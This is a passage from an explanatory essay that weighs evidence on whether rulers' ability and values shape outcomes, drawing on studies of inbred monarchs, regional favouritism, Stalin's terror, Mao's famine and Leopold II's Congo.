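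Woods was a Social Darwinist, which is a good reason to distrust his grades. But he thought that marriages among successful dynasties produced superior rulers, so his prejudice should have led him to overrate inbred kings. That would tend to hide the harm from inbreeding. The estimates relating inbreeding to territory and urban population don't use his grades, so the finding that kings who were more inbred lost land doesn't depend on them.

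Ottinger and Voigtländer also had a research assistant regrade the rulers using encyclopedias. The assistant could judge 171 of them, and gave 98 the same grade as Woods had and 20 the opposite one. With new grades for both rulers and states, the association between ability and performance fell from 0.62 to 0.46. The new grades are only a partial check, because encyclopedia writers may have kept the old habit of judging kings by results.

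Conquest raises a different problem, because one state's gain is often another's loss. If a clever king takes a province from a foolish one, counting both the gain and the loss uses one event as two pieces of evidence. Ottinger and Voigtländer corrected for this by subtracting from each winner's gain any land that might have come from another state in the study. Charles VII of France gained about 81,000 square kilometres while England lost 57,000, so they credited him with only 24,000. After the correction, the estimated effect of ability on territory was 18 per cent, slightly higher than before.

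The correction fixes the counting, but conquest still does not necessarily benefit anyone's subjects. Under Maria Theresa, Austria lost Silesia to Prussia but gained land from Poland, and its territory grew by 7 per cent overall. That counts as a success for Austria, but it does not show whether Austrians or Poles lived better as a result. Urban population is a similarly flawed measure of welfare, because able rulers increased it mostly by acquiring cities, while the cities they already had grew no faster on average.

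### What subjects gained

Ottinger and Voigtländer also looked at outcomes closer to welfare by breaking Woods's broad grade into parts. They found that abler rulers improved law and order, public finances, farming, trade and their people's living conditions. Abler rulers were also less likely to fight foreign wars and won a larger share of their battles. Fewer wars probably meant fewer deaths, although Ottinger and Voigtländer did not count deaths.

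Ottinger and Voigtländer measured income using estimates of yearly output in six states. A one-standard-deviation increase in a ruler's ability raised growth in income per head by about 0.2 percentage points a year, roughly equal to the average growth rate at the time. Over a twenty-year reign that would leave people about 4 per cent richer. These estimates are tentative, because economic historians have to reconstruct output from wages and prices, and the Spanish figures exist only at ten-year intervals.

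The evidence therefore concerns income and living conditions, and to a lesser extent violence, but includes little about health. Woods considered political liberty along with about a dozen other things, but he gave each state a single grade, which can't show whether able kings allowed more liberty.

### Ability without values

The study is useful here mainly because it largely separates the effect of rulers' ability from that of their values. Leader effects in modern growth data combine competence and goodwill, but this study compares monarchs who differed mostly in mental ability. So ability alone can produce large leader effects, at least when rulers face weak constraints, and a large effect doesn't prove that values played a part.

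The results also do not show that values mattered little. Much of what the study measures is financial and military success, which kings of almost every character wanted. Greater ability would have helped a benevolent king and a vain one alike to achieve it. They would have differed more in how they used the money, and a measure of the state's success reveals little about that.

Ottinger and Voigtländer use Woods's grades for intellect, and their article reports no test of whether rulers with better moral grades had more successful states or better-off subjects. Woods used the moral grades to argue that character is hereditary. They seem to offer a more direct test of values, but it would face the same difficulty as the simple comparison for ability, because historians may think better of a king's character when his reign went well. Inbreeding could not easily solve this problem, because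 if it made rulers both duller and crueller, it could not by itself separate the effects of the two.

Woods's grades also do not fully separate intellect from character. He wrote that he left moral traits out of his grades for intellect as far as possible, but his note on Carlos III calls the king "just, and sincere", and his note on Peter III of Russia, according to Ottinger and Voigtländer, includes "dissolute, violent". His opinion of rulers' values may have influenced his grades for their ability.

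### Heirs and the long view

Hereditary rule also affects incentives. Mancur Olson argued that subjects have good reason to say "long live the king", because a ruler who expects to stay gains more from a prosperous country than one who expects to leave soon. A ruler who wants his child to succeed him also has reason to care about the country's prosperity after his death, while one without an heir may prefer to take what he can.

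In *The Logic of Hereditary Rule* (2017), Besley and Reynal-Querol tested whether growth fits this argument, using leaders in power between 1874 and 2004. They counted leaders as hereditary if a parent or grandparent had also led the country. Where constraints were weak, growth averaged 1.92 per cent a year under hereditary leaders and 0.89 per cent under others. The gap was about 1.8 percentage points after Besley and Reynal-Querol allowed for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide good and bad years. Where constraints were strong, hereditary leaders had no advantage. Hereditary leaders also served longer on average, 11.5 years against 4.8, as Olson's argument suggests.

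Besley and Reynal-Querol's explanation differs slightly from Olson's. In their model, good policy costs the ruler *c*, and he gets a benefit *B* from seeing his child succeed him. A group of powerful people decides whether the child will. If he governs badly, they accept the child only if the child happens to be popular, which has probability π. If he governs well, they accept the child for certain. Good policy therefore pays when

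(1 − π)*B* > *c*

If *B* is 40 and *c* is 10, a ruler whose child has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding anyway gains 20 from good policy. This is more than *c*, so he will choose it. If the child's chance is already 90 per cent, the gain is only 4, and he won't. The model therefore fits the older European monarchies badly, because birth usually settled the succession however the father had governed. Olson's simpler argument can still apply to them, since a king may want to leave his son a rich country even if the son is sure to succeed him.

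The evidence on growth is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. Besley and Reynal-Querol warn against reading it as cause and effect, partly because they also found that hereditary rule was more likely to end after slow growth. They take this as support for their model, but it also means that dynasties tend to survive in countries that are growing well for other reasons. They report that their results held up when they used the sex of a monarch's first-born child, which is largely a matter of chance, to predict whether the dynasty would continue.

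Even if heirs do cause faster growth, this would not show that hereditary rulers are benevolent. In the simple model of a ruler's choices, love for a son is one of the ruler's own ends, and the weight *a* on subjects' welfare can still be zero. A ruler with that weight at zero still has reason to protect property and build roads, because his son will inherit the revenue.

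## Leaders' birthplaces, education and personality

A ruler may care more about people from his home town or ethnic group than about his other subjects. This partiality is easier to detect than general goodwill because biographers record where rulers come from. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), built a $100 million palace complex in his remote ancestral town of Gbadolite. The town also got the country's best supply of water, electricity and medical services, and an airport that could handle Concorde.

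### Lights around a leader's birthplace

Hodler and Raschky (2014), in *Regional Favoritism*, used satellite images of the earth at night to find out how common this is. They measured the light given off by each of 38,427 regions in 126 countries every year from 1992 to 2009, and recorded which region was the birthplace of the country's leader that year. Light is a rough measure of income, and it is available for small regions that have no income data.

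Their method compares each region with itself in other years, after removing whatever happened to the whole country in the same year. If a region becomes 10 per cent brighter when a native takes power, while the rest of the country becomes 6 per cent brighter, the method attributes roughly 4 per cent to the new leader. Neither a region's long-standing wealth nor a national boom distorts the result. A region might still produce a leader because it was already getting richer, so Hodler and Raschky also looked at regions shortly before they became a leader's birth region and shortly after they stopped being one.

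On average, a leader's birth region was about 4 per cent brighter at night while he was in power, which corresponds to about 1 per cent more income. In countries with weak political institutions, it was about 30 per cent brighter and 9 per cent richer. Foreign aid and oil revenue increased this favouritism in countries with weak institutions but not in those with better ones. Favouritism also grew the longer a leader stayed in office, and it grew faster after about twelve years, by which time term limits would have removed most democratic leaders.

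Later work supports the main result. Düben, Hodler and Raschky (2026), in *Regional Favoritism*, repeated the test with new data and many more countries, and again found a larger effect where institutions were undemocratic. Asatryan, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *Favoritism and firms*, found that firms near a leader's birthplace sold more and employed more workers once the leader was in office.

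The timing is less certain. Hodler and Raschky found that leaders needed a few years to start favouring their birth regions and that the benefits disappeared after they left. Bora (2025), in *Birthplace Favoritism Revisited*, confirmed the original findings, but in images from a better satellite between 2012 and 2025, the extra light appeared as soon as a leader took power and lingered after he left. Bora's more frequent images are better for studying timing, but they also cover a different period.

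These results show where income went, not whether the country as a whole gained or lost. Favouritism can also affect survival. Bommer, Dreher and Perez Alvarez found that the American government gave substantially more disaster relief when a disaster hit the birth region of the affected country's leader. *One Mandarin Benefits the Whole Clan* (Do, Nguyen and Tran, 2016) cites research by Kung and Zhou, who found that during China's famine of 1959 to 1961, the home prefectures of members of the Communist Party's Central Committee received more grain and had fewer deaths.

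### Roads in Kenya

Night lights can't show which policies a leader used. In *The Value of Democracy* (2015), Burgess, Jedwab and colleagues studied a single policy, road building in Kenya from 1963 to 2011. Roads took about 15 per cent of the development budget, and the president's office closely controlled where they were built. Because of how the British had drawn the borders, 38 of the 41 districts had a majority ethnic group.

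Kenya is unusually informative because two of its presidents each ruled with and without legal opposition parties. Jomo Kenyatta, a Kikuyu, became the country's first leader in 1963 and banned the main opposition party in 1969. When he died in 1978, his vice-president, Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, succeeded him and kept the one-party state. Foreign donors forced Moi to legalise other parties by suspending aid. He won elections in 1992 and 1997 with the help of widespread fraud. Mwai Kibaki, another Kikuyu, won a fairly free election in 2002.

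Burgess and colleagues divided each district's share of road spending by its share of the population, so a score of 1 means spending in proportion to population. Districts that shared the president's ethnicity got about twice their proportional share over the whole period, and almost three times that share in the one-party years. In the multi-party years, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

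Government accounts might be unreliable, so the researchers also measured the paved roads on eleven old Michelin maps. On these maps, the president's districts got almost five times their proportional share of new paved road over the whole period. The researchers then worked out where the roads would have gone if Kenya had always paved the route with the most potential trade, judged by the populations of the two towns it connected and the distance between them. The president's districts had no advantage in this imaginary network, which had the same total length as the real one, so geography is unlikely to explain the pattern.

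The next table shows how much more the Kikuyu and Kalenjin districts received than districts where other groups were the majority. The unit is the national average per head, so +1 means an extra amount equal to that average.

| President and period | Kikuyu districts | Kalenjin districts |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyatta (Kikuyu), multi-party, 1963–69 | −0.44 | −0.57 |
| Kenyatta, one-party, 1970–78 | +0.96 | −0.17 |
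| Moi (Kalenjin), one-party, 1979–92 | +0.66 | +1.88 |
| Moi, multi-party, 1993–2002 | −0.88 | +0.70 |
| Kibaki (Kikuyu), multi-party, 2003–11 | 0.00 | −0.60 |

Only the +0.96 and +1.88 estimates are statistically distinguishable from zero, and both are for the ruling president's own group in the years without opposition parties. Kenyatta was presumably partial to the Kikuyu before opposition parties were banned in 1969, but spending in Kikuyu districts more than doubled within a few years of the ban. A ruler's partiality can evidently stay hidden until the constraints on him weaken.

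The evidence that democracy ended the favouritism is weaker than the evidence that the favouritism existed. Under Moi, the gap between Kalenjin and Kikuyu districts was larger after 1992 (1.58) than before (1.22), although the later estimate is too imprecise to rule out no gap. In the main estimate for the multi-party years, the president's districts still received about 40 per cent more than their proportional share. The comparison depends on 13 Kikuyu and Kalenjin districts and on two transfers of power between the groups. However, while Moi was still president, spending in Kalenjin districts fell gradually towards their proportional share, from nearly three times that level.

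### Affection or self-interest

Kenyatta and Moi may have felt no special affection for their own groups. Burgess and colleagues show this with a model of a president who wants only to steal. He taxes everyone equally, keeps what he doesn't spend, and falls from power if his own ethnic group abandons him. The law, the press and parliament limit how unequally he can spend:

spending per head on any group ≤ θ × average spending per head

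If θ is 1, the president has to treat everyone equally, and a higher θ means weaker constraints on him. He raises taxes as high as he can and then gives his own group just enough to keep its support. The group accepts this because a president from the other group would take even more from it. It therefore gets more roads than the other group but gains little from having one of its own in power, and both groups are worse off than under an honest government.

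Their formula gives a θ of about 2.7 for Moi's one-party years. The roads therefore show how weak the constraints on Moi were, but not why he favoured the Kalenjin. In 1982 junior members of the air force tried to overthrow him, and he then replaced the heads of the army and police with Kalenjin loyalists. He therefore had good reason to keep the Kalenjin happy, whether or not he liked them.

Elections can create a similar incentive. *Ethnic Favoritism* (De Luca, Hodler and colleagues, 2018) examined night lights in the homelands of ethnic groups in about 140 countries. A homeland was 7 to 10 per cent brighter when a member of that group led the country. This was as true outside Africa as within it, and democracy did little to prevent it. The effect tended to be largest in regimes that mixed democratic and autocratic features, as Kenya's did for most of its multi-party years.

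The two studies may disagree because night lights reflect every kind of favour, while Burgess and colleagues measured only roads. In Kenya, the president's group also got about 65 per cent more cabinet posts than it would have had in proportion to its population, and this didn't change when opposition parties became legal, so democracy may have curbed the most visible favours more than the rest.

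De Luca and colleagues found that leaders favoured their own groups partly to win elections, but think altruism probably matters too. Favouring one's own group can also correct an old injustice. All Bolivia's presidents had been of Spanish descent until voters elected Evo Morales, an Aymara. His government spent gas and mineral revenue on clinics, roads and electricity in the poor indigenous highlands, and maternal mortality fell sharply. Indigenous people in the lowlands complained that he neglected them.

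Favours to people who can offer nothing in return are better evidence of values. Do, Nguyen and Tran looked for such favours in Vietnam, where the Communist Party appoints officials with almost no say from ordinary voters. They followed ranking officials from 2000 to 2010 and checked whether a promotion brought the official's ancestral commune new facilities, such as a clean water supply, a school or a market. A commune has at most a few thousand households, too few to help anyone's career in the capital.

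Within three years of a promotion, the official's home commune had gained an average of 0.23 extra kinds of facility, or about one for every four promotions. Similar communes in the same district gained nothing. The effect was stronger where people spent more on ancestor worship and sent more money to relatives. Few officials could have hoped to use the facilities themselves, because they lived in cities. Do and colleagues checked about 200 officials and found none who lived in his home commune.

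This is good evidence that many officials care about their home communes, or at least about their reputation there. It is less certain that dictators do, because they have other reasons to look after a home town. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya turned his birthplace, Sirte, from an unknown village into the seat of parliament, and his forces made their last stand there in 2011.

Ministers also favour their birthplaces. *Favoritism by the Governing Elite* (2023) found that these places were about 9 per cent brighter at night on average, mostly because of the African countries in the sample. Some of the extra light that researchers attribute to a ruler's favouritism may therefore be due to other powerful people from the same place.

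Even a ruler who genuinely prefers the people of his home region may care a good deal about all his subjects or hardly at all about any of them, because favoritism shows only his relative concern. In the earlier example of a ruler with gas wells, spending on clinics was 100*a*², where *a* is the weight he gives to his subjects' welfare. If he gives his home region a weight of 0.5 and an equally large region elsewhere 0.29, he will spend 25 units at home and about 8 in the other region, or roughly three times as much at home. With weights of 0.05 and 0.029, the ratio is the same, but he spends almost nothing on either region.

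### Education

A leader's education is as easy to record as his birthplace but harder to interpret. In *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011) used data on more than 1,000 leaders between 1875 and 2004. They studied leaders who died in office and found that economic growth was higher under highly educated leaders and tended to fall when one of them died.

Carnes and Lupu (2016), in *What Good Is a College Degree?*, came to the opposite conclusion. They found that countries did no better under leaders with degrees, members of the US Congress with degrees passed no more bills, and Brazilian mayors with degrees were no less corrupt. It is therefore doubtful that educated leaders govern better. If they do, the reason is probably skill more than values, since a president may learn from an economics degree what causes inflation without coming to care about the people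 it hurts.

Studying abroad may have more effect on what leaders value. Gift and Krcmaric (2017) found in *Who Democratizes?* that non-Western countries were more likely to become democratic under leaders who had attended Western universities. An autocrat has little selfish reason to grant political freedom. These leaders may have come to believe in democracy as students, but they may also have made friends in the West whose good opinion or help they wanted later, which would be an incentive rather than a change in values. One of the striking exceptions is Bashar al-Assad, who trained as an eye doctor in London before he inherited the presidency of Syria, where his forces later killed many thousands of civilians.

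### Soldiers and rebels

Leaders' earlier careers help to predict whether they will go to war. Horowitz, Stam and Ellis (2015), in *Why Leaders Fight*, collected the life histories of more than 2,000 heads of state and government since 1875. Earlier work by Horowitz and Stam with these data found that former rebels and leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were the most likely to start wars and smaller military disputes.

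Military training alone does not explain the difference between soldiers with and without combat experience, since both have had it. Men who have fought may hate war more, which would be a difference in values, or they may just have a more accurate idea of how badly wars can go. Former rebels have already risked their lives for a cause and won, so they may be unusually willing to take risks, or they may think that force works because it worked for them. We can therefore learn something about the danger of violence under a leader from his career, but not whether his values or his beliefs are responsible.

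### Personality ratings

Personality seems closer to values than birthplace or education does. Psychologists describe psychopaths as callous and feeling little remorse, which almost describes people who give no weight to the welfare of others. Narcissists crave admiration, so a narcissistic ruler may pursue personal ends such as statues and parades. Agreeableness, one of the Big Five personality traits, includes kindness and willingness to cooperate.

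Because rulers rarely take personality tests, Nai and Toros (2020), in *The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen*, used ratings by experts on each country's politics. The experts rated autocrats as less agreeable than other leaders, and as more narcissistic, psychopathic and manipulative. The study covered only leaders who had stood in elections, which excludes kings and most military dictators. Only a small minority of the leaders studied were autocrats.

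The bigger problem is that the experts knew what these leaders had done. If an expert calls a president callous because he jailed journalists, the rating can't help explain why he jailed them. Woods's grades for European kings had the same weakness, but inbreeding gave economists a way around it. Nobody has found a similar way to study kindness. Ratings based only on letters, school reports and testimony from before a leader took power would be more convincing, although people may remember a dictator's childhood differently once he is in power.

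### How countries choose their leaders

Even an accurately measured trait may not cause what happens under a leader, because countries don't choose leaders at random. A country that expects a war may turn to a general, and a ruling party that already wants Western loans may promote someone with a Western degree. The war or the loans might have come under another leader too.

Studying leaders who died in office only partly solves this problem. Illness determines when an educated president leaves power, but not which countries had educated presidents to begin with, or whether those presidents also had richer families and better advisers. The research on birthplaces is less vulnerable because it compares the same region before, during and after a native's rule. De Luca and colleagues, for example, found that the homelands of future leaders were not significantly brighter at night in the years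 before they took power.

Selection can also hide the effect of values. Suppose that in some country, only people who give their subjects' welfare a weight between 0 and 0.2 survive the struggle for power. In the gas wells example, these rulers would spend between 0 and 4 units out of 100 on clinics. A researcher who compared them would conclude that a ruler's goodwill hardly matters, although a ruler with a weight of 1 would spend all 100 units.

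## The deaths of Stalin and Mao

Joseph Stalin died of illness on 5 March 1953, as did Mao Zedong on 9 September 1976. In each case the ruling party, official ideology and state remained in place, and men who had served under the dead ruler took over. If repression or economic policy then changed sharply, the ruler's absence is a plausible cause. Two deaths are too few to show how often rulers matter, which is why the statistical study examined 57. But surviving documents record some of what Stalin and Mao ordered and knew, which growth figures cannot show.

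### Quotas and signed lists, 1937 to 1938

In 1937 and 1938 the Soviet authorities shot 681,692 people in cases handled by the NKVD, the political police, compared with 1,118 in 1936. Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov (1993), in *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years*, took these figures from newly opened police archives. Earlier estimates for the two years ranged from 500,000 to 7 million. The count includes some people arrested for non-political reasons and leaves out about 160,000 recorded deaths in camps and prisons.

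Stalin's own part is well documented. In *The Great Terror*, Gregory describes a secret telegram of 3 July 1937 in which Stalin gave 65 regions five days to list enemies "to be shot". Over the next four weeks he met Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the NKVD, fifteen times. The result was Order No. 00447, which Stalin approved and which gave each region one quota for executions and another for prison sentences, usually of eight to ten years. The quotas added up to 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison sentences in four months. The targets included former kulaks (better-off peasants), priests, members of banned parties and ordinary criminals. Interrogators routinely tortured people to get confessions. Panels of three officials passed sentence without seeing the accused, and the Leningrad panel condemned 658 people in one day.

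*NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)* (Orton, 2023) reports that the operation lasted fifteen months and killed nearly 400,000 people, about five times the first quota. Regional officials were partly responsible for the increase. The order forbade them to exceed their quotas without permission but invited them to request higher ones, and they feared that not asking would look disloyal. But the Politburo, the party's top committee, kept approving their requests. Bukovsky Archive's *1937 to 1952*, a catalogue of Soviet documents, lists a January 1938 decision to raise the quotas in 22 republics and regions, and a February decision to allow 30,000 more arrests in Ukraine.

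Stalin also approved the deaths of individuals. Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the party, told its congress in 1956 that Yezhov had sent Stalin 383 lists of officials, officers and others, with the punishments already decided. Khrushchev did not mention that four of the men sitting behind him had signed lists too, according to Muzeum Pamięci Sybiru, a Polish museum. The lists covered roughly 44,000 people, a small fraction of those shot. Local police chose most of the victims to fill the quotas, and Stalin had probably never heard of them.

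Stalin began the operation by telegram and ended it the same way on 17 November 1938. According to the Hoover Institution, he then blamed the secret police, and its head, Yezhov, was among those executed. Although Stalin was in power from 1930 to 1953, about 87 per cent of the recorded political executions in that period took place in 1937 and 1938, so his character alone can't explain why the killing peaked when it did. But few other people could have started and stopped it by telegram.

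### The spring of 1953

Mass shootings had ended long before 1953, and the state had no death penalty from 1947 to 1950. But the number of prisoners had grown. Camps, labour colonies and prisons held about 2.0 million people at the start of 1939, near the end of the terror. On 26 March 1953 the new police minister, Lavrenty Beria, put the total at 2,526,402, according to the Russian article *«Холодное лето 1953 года»* ("The Cold Summer of 1953").

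Tikhonov writes in *The End of the Gulag* that within about a week of Stalin's death, Beria issued directives to close the most publicised political cases, including the Doctors' Plot, in which the police had accused Kremlin doctors of murdering Soviet leaders. On 26 March he proposed an amnesty, and the newspapers published the decree the next day. Over the following three months the camps released about 1.5 million people, some 60 per cent of all prisoners. By 1960 the number of prisoners had fallen to 600,000, according to archival research reported by Eesti.ca.

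The amnesty did little for political prisoners. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Release of Prisoners from the GULAG* explains that it covered people with sentences of up to five years, mothers of young children, the old and the incurably ill. Time reported in 1953 that the decree excluded anyone serving more than five years for "counterrevolutionary crimes", and that many of those released were minor offenders who had arrived late for work or stolen a few nuts and bolts. Political prisoners rose up in several camps in 1953 and 1954. Gulag: Many Days, Many Lives' *Death of Stalin* says these revolts contributed to the later reductions.

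Most of the decline in political executions came in 1938, while Stalin was alive. The clearest change after his death was in how Soviet leaders treated defeated rivals. Beria, whom they shot in December 1953, was the last major Soviet politician to be executed. When Khrushchev defeated Molotov, Malenkov and Kaganovich in 1957, they lost their posts but lived into old age.

### Why Stalin's successors emptied the camps

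Tikhonov argues that Stalin's death triggered the 1953 amnesty but was not the underlying reason for it. Police officials had planned something similar in 1949 and in 1951, when a deputy minister named Mamulov proposed moving 1.8 million prisoners from the camps into exile in remote regions. The camps cost the state eight billion roubles a year and turned petty offenders into professional criminals. The prisoners freed in 1953 had committed almost the same mix of offences as those on Mamulov's list. Unrest had also made the camps harder to run, so they might have shrunk somewhat even if Stalin had lived.

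But the plan's existence is also evidence that Stalin mattered. Officials had wanted to shrink the camps for years, and the government did it three weeks after he died. It also went further than they had proposed, since under Mamulov's plan exiles would still have had to work on the ministry's projects. The evidence is weaker because the ministry, rather than Stalin himself, rejected the plan in 1951, after the head of the Gulag, the camp administration, warned that it would damage the economy.

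The new leaders probably acted so quickly because their position had changed rather than their values, as with Niyazov's successor in Turkmenistan. Beria had run the secret police for Stalin for years, and Molotov and Kaganovich had signed death lists. The new leaders had good reason to fear a revival of the terror, because the police had executed 848 of the 1,966 delegates to the 1934 party congress. No single leader was yet strong enough to use terror safely against the others. They also needed public goodwill, and Russian governments had traditionally granted amnesties when a tsar died.

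After his arrest, Beria (1953) wrote in *Letter from Beria to Malenkov, 1 July 1953* that he had worked "not to let all of us flop without comrade Stalin". He was pleading for his life, so the letter is weak evidence of what he had wanted, but he was appealing to the leaders' shared interest in staying in power. Stalin's death had a very large effect on freedom from imprisonment, but much of that effect may have come from a change in the leaders' incentives.

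### How the Great Leap Forward caused a famine

The Great Leap Forward, begun in 1958, was Mao's attempt to industrialise China rapidly. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describes how it made the countryside vulnerable to famine. The state had abolished private farms and grain markets, banned private grain storage and stopped peasants from moving away. Villagers ate in communal kitchens, and when the kitchens ran out of food, they had almost no other source of it. Each autumn the government collected grain to feed the cities, to trade abroad for machinery and to build reserves.

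In 1959 grain production per head fell by about 15 per cent, because of bad weather and because the Leap had moved farm workers to other projects and weakened their incentive to work. The government nevertheless took a larger share of the harvest than in 1958. Local grain stores ran out in early 1960, and deaths peaked that spring.

Local officials exaggerated their harvests, which helped to hide the shortage. The central government later said that these false reports had misled it into taking too much grain. This excuse suited the leadership, which also ran propaganda campaigns blaming bad weather and corrupt officials. But Mao had made honest reporting dangerous. In late 1958 and early 1959 he had called for more realistic targets. Then, at a meeting of party leaders at Lushan in the summer of 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap in a private letter to him. Mao circulated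 the letter, had Peng dismissed and began a campaign against "right opportunists". The party returned to radical policies about three months before the state collected that year's grain, and officials who admitted to a poor harvest now risked being seen as critics like Peng.

Meng and colleagues cite Coale's estimate of 16.5 million famine deaths, Banister's of 30 million and Dikötter's of 45 million. The estimates differ because nobody counted famine deaths. Researchers have to estimate total deaths, including those officials failed to record, and then subtract the number of people who would have died anyway. China had roughly 650 million people, so lowering the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand adds about two million famine deaths over three years. Researchers also disagree about how far to trust local party archives, on which Dikötter relied heavily.

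### Rigid quotas and ambitious officials

Meng and colleagues calculate that the countryside still had about 2,329 calories per person per day after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, and that 804 would have been enough to prevent mass deaths. The famine therefore depended on a very unequal distribution of food among rural areas. Death rates were higher in areas that produced more grain per head.

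Their explanation is that the state fixed each area's deliveries in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive areas. Suppose that people need 180 kilograms of grain a year to survive. The state expects a harvest of 500 kilograms per person in a rich district and 300 in a poor one, and orders them to deliver 250 and 50, so that each keeps 250. Then both harvests fall by 15 per cent, to 425 and 255. If the orders stay the same, the rich district keeps 175 kilograms per person, too little to survive on, while the poor one keeps 205. If the state had instead taken the planned share of each actual harvest, both would have kept about 212. Meng and colleagues estimate that this inflexibility accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths.

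Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, emphasised the ambitions of provincial leaders, some of whom were full members of the party's Central Committee and others only alternate members, a rank below. As Farley (2011) explains the argument in *Displays of Loyalty…*, full members had little hope of promotion to the Politburo, because veterans of the revolution held most of its seats, while alternates could still become full members and so had more to gain from showing zeal. Kung and Chen found that provinces under alternates delivered more excess grain and had about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people. They concluded that political rank explained about 17 per cent of the excess death rate.

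This finding is now doubtful. *American Political Science Review*'s *Expression of Concern* (2023) warned that errors in the article may make its core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable. Kung's *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014) had used a different method, comparing officials ranked just above and just below the line between the two grades, and also found a difference in grain procurement. But Kung co-wrote the original article, so this is not an independent check.

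Even if both studies are right, we can't use them to work out what share of the deaths to blame on Mao, because they compare provinces and every province had the same ruler. If he had doubled the death toll everywhere, a comparison between provinces might not show it. Officials competed to show zeal for a programme that Mao had launched and, after Lushan, protected from criticism.

Rigid procurement was not enough to cause a famine either. Meng and colleagues write that the procurement system remained largely unchanged after 1961, but the state cut its share from a peak of almost 30 per cent of the harvest to about 10 per cent by 1965, and no famine followed. Mao was in power during both the famine and the recovery, as Stalin was during both the terror and its end, so the ruler's values can be only part of the explanation.

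### China after 1976

Mao's death is more informative about economic policy than about the famine, which had ended fifteen years earlier. In the data that Jones and Olken used, income per head grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and by 5.9 per cent a year afterwards. The faster growth made people almost four times as rich between 1976 and 2000, whereas growth at the earlier rate would have made them about 50 per cent richer.

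Farmers and provincial officials began one of China's most important market reforms, which let households farm their own plots and keep what they produced beyond a quota. In 1978 villagers in Xiaogang, in Anhui province, secretly divided up their collective's land. The provincial party leader, Wan Li, tolerated such experiments while national policy still forbade them. Deng Xiaoping, who became the most powerful leader in 1978 and usually gets the credit for moving China towards markets, publicly supported them only in 1980.

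Household farming had also spread after the famine, especially in Anhui, until Mao suppressed it in 1962. Farmers therefore tried much the same solution under both rulers, but only Deng allowed it to continue. This supports the view that leaders have a large effect, even if Deng invented little. It is weaker evidence that he cared more about peasants than Mao did. Deng had helped run the Great Leap as the party's general secretary, and he may simply have learned from its failure. He was also much less willing to give up political control than economic control, and in 1989 he sent the army against protesters in Beijing.

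The difference in growth rates may overstate the effect of replacing Mao. China in 1976 was poor and had just been through a decade of political turmoil, so almost any stable government might have achieved faster growth. But Mao had started the turmoil, so stability under him was far from certain.

### Cruelty, false belief and indifference

A ruler can cause mass death because he wants people to suffer, because he is wrong about the facts or because he doesn't care. Cruelty and indifference both describe *a*, the weight a ruler gives to subjects' welfare, but a mistaken ruler may have any value of *a*. One way to distinguish these cases is by what the ruler does once he learns the truth. A ruler who cares will change course, while an indifferent one will change only if the deaths threaten something else he wants.

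Stalin knew about the killing because he ordered it, but he may have been mistaken about the threat. Gregory writes that Stalin remained convinced his enemies were multiplying, and that regional officials and forced confessions added to his fears. But a false belief in conspiracies doesn't explain the quotas, which fixed the number of deaths before the police had chosen most of the victims. Stalin must have accepted that many innocent people would die for his security, which suggests that he gave their lives almost no weight. It is harder to show that he wanted suffering for its own sake, since he stopped the operation once it no longer served him.

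False belief explains more of Mao's conduct, at least until the summer of 1959. There is little sign that he wanted peasants to die. Meng and colleagues note that the famine mainly struck the rural population, on whose support the regime depended. After the Lushan conference that summer, ignorance is a much weaker excuse, because he had heard the criticism and punished the critic.

The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, and it ended the famine only in 1961, when it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and used up 30 million tons of reserves. At the survival ration Meng and colleagues use, that grain would feed more than 350 million people for a year. If most of it was already in storage in early 1960, the government could have prevented a large share of the deaths. Mao may not have known how many people were starving that winter, but a ruler who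 cared much about their lives would have tried harder to find out.

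## Leopold II in Belgium and in the Congo

Leopold II ruled two countries at once under very different constraints. His reign therefore allows the opposite comparison to the deaths of Stalin and Mao, when the ruler changed but the state stayed much the same. As king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909, he had to work with a constitution and an elected parliament. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a territory more than seventy times the size of Belgium, where no institution could overrule him. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, treats this as close to a perfect natural experiment and argues that Leopold governed Belgium well and the Congo atrociously because the two countries' institutions gave him different incentives.

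### Reform in Belgium

Leopold had more power than most constitutional monarchs. He twice removed cabinets whose policies he disliked, and he openly regretted that the constitution limited his power. During his reign Belgium industrialised rapidly and workers gained the right to strike. A law of 1889 banned the employment of children under twelve and limited older children to twelve hours a day. Bueno de Mesquita credits the king with helping bring about these reforms, along with public works, votes for all men and compulsory primary schooling.

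This gives Leopold too much credit. Strikes and riots in 1886 had frightened the government before it passed the child labour law. Parliament gave all men the vote in 1893 during a general strike, but gave extra votes to some richer and better-educated men. Schooling became compulsory only in 1914, five years after Leopold died. Bueno de Mesquita also claims that Leopold sped up the growth of Belgian energy use, a rough guide to economic activity. But his own equation implies that energy use grew about half as fast in Leopold's years as in the other years between 1830 and 1991.

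Belgians gained income and political freedom under Leopold, but mostly because of industry, parliament and pressure from workers. The king supported some reforms and failed to stop others.

### Rubber in the Congo

Leopold never set foot in the Congo. He had persuaded other governments to recognise his claim by promising to end the slave trade there, but his new state was soon close to bankruptcy. Then the invention of the pneumatic tyre, around 1890, created a huge demand for rubber, which grew wild in the Congo's forests. Leopold declared nearly all the land state property. He gave Abir and Anversoise, two companies in which he was the majority shareholder, a monopoly on the rubber in large areas of the north.

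Lowes and Montero, in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, describe how the companies collected the rubber. One or two European agents ran each post and earned more if they delivered more rubber. They counted the men in the surrounding villages and ordered each to bring in about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks. In one district, meeting this quota took about ten days out of fourteen. Armed sentries, usually from other parts of the Congo, enforced it. If a man fell short, they might whip him, kill him or hold his family hostage until he delivered. They also imprisoned chiefs, 44 of them in the villages around a single post in July 1902.

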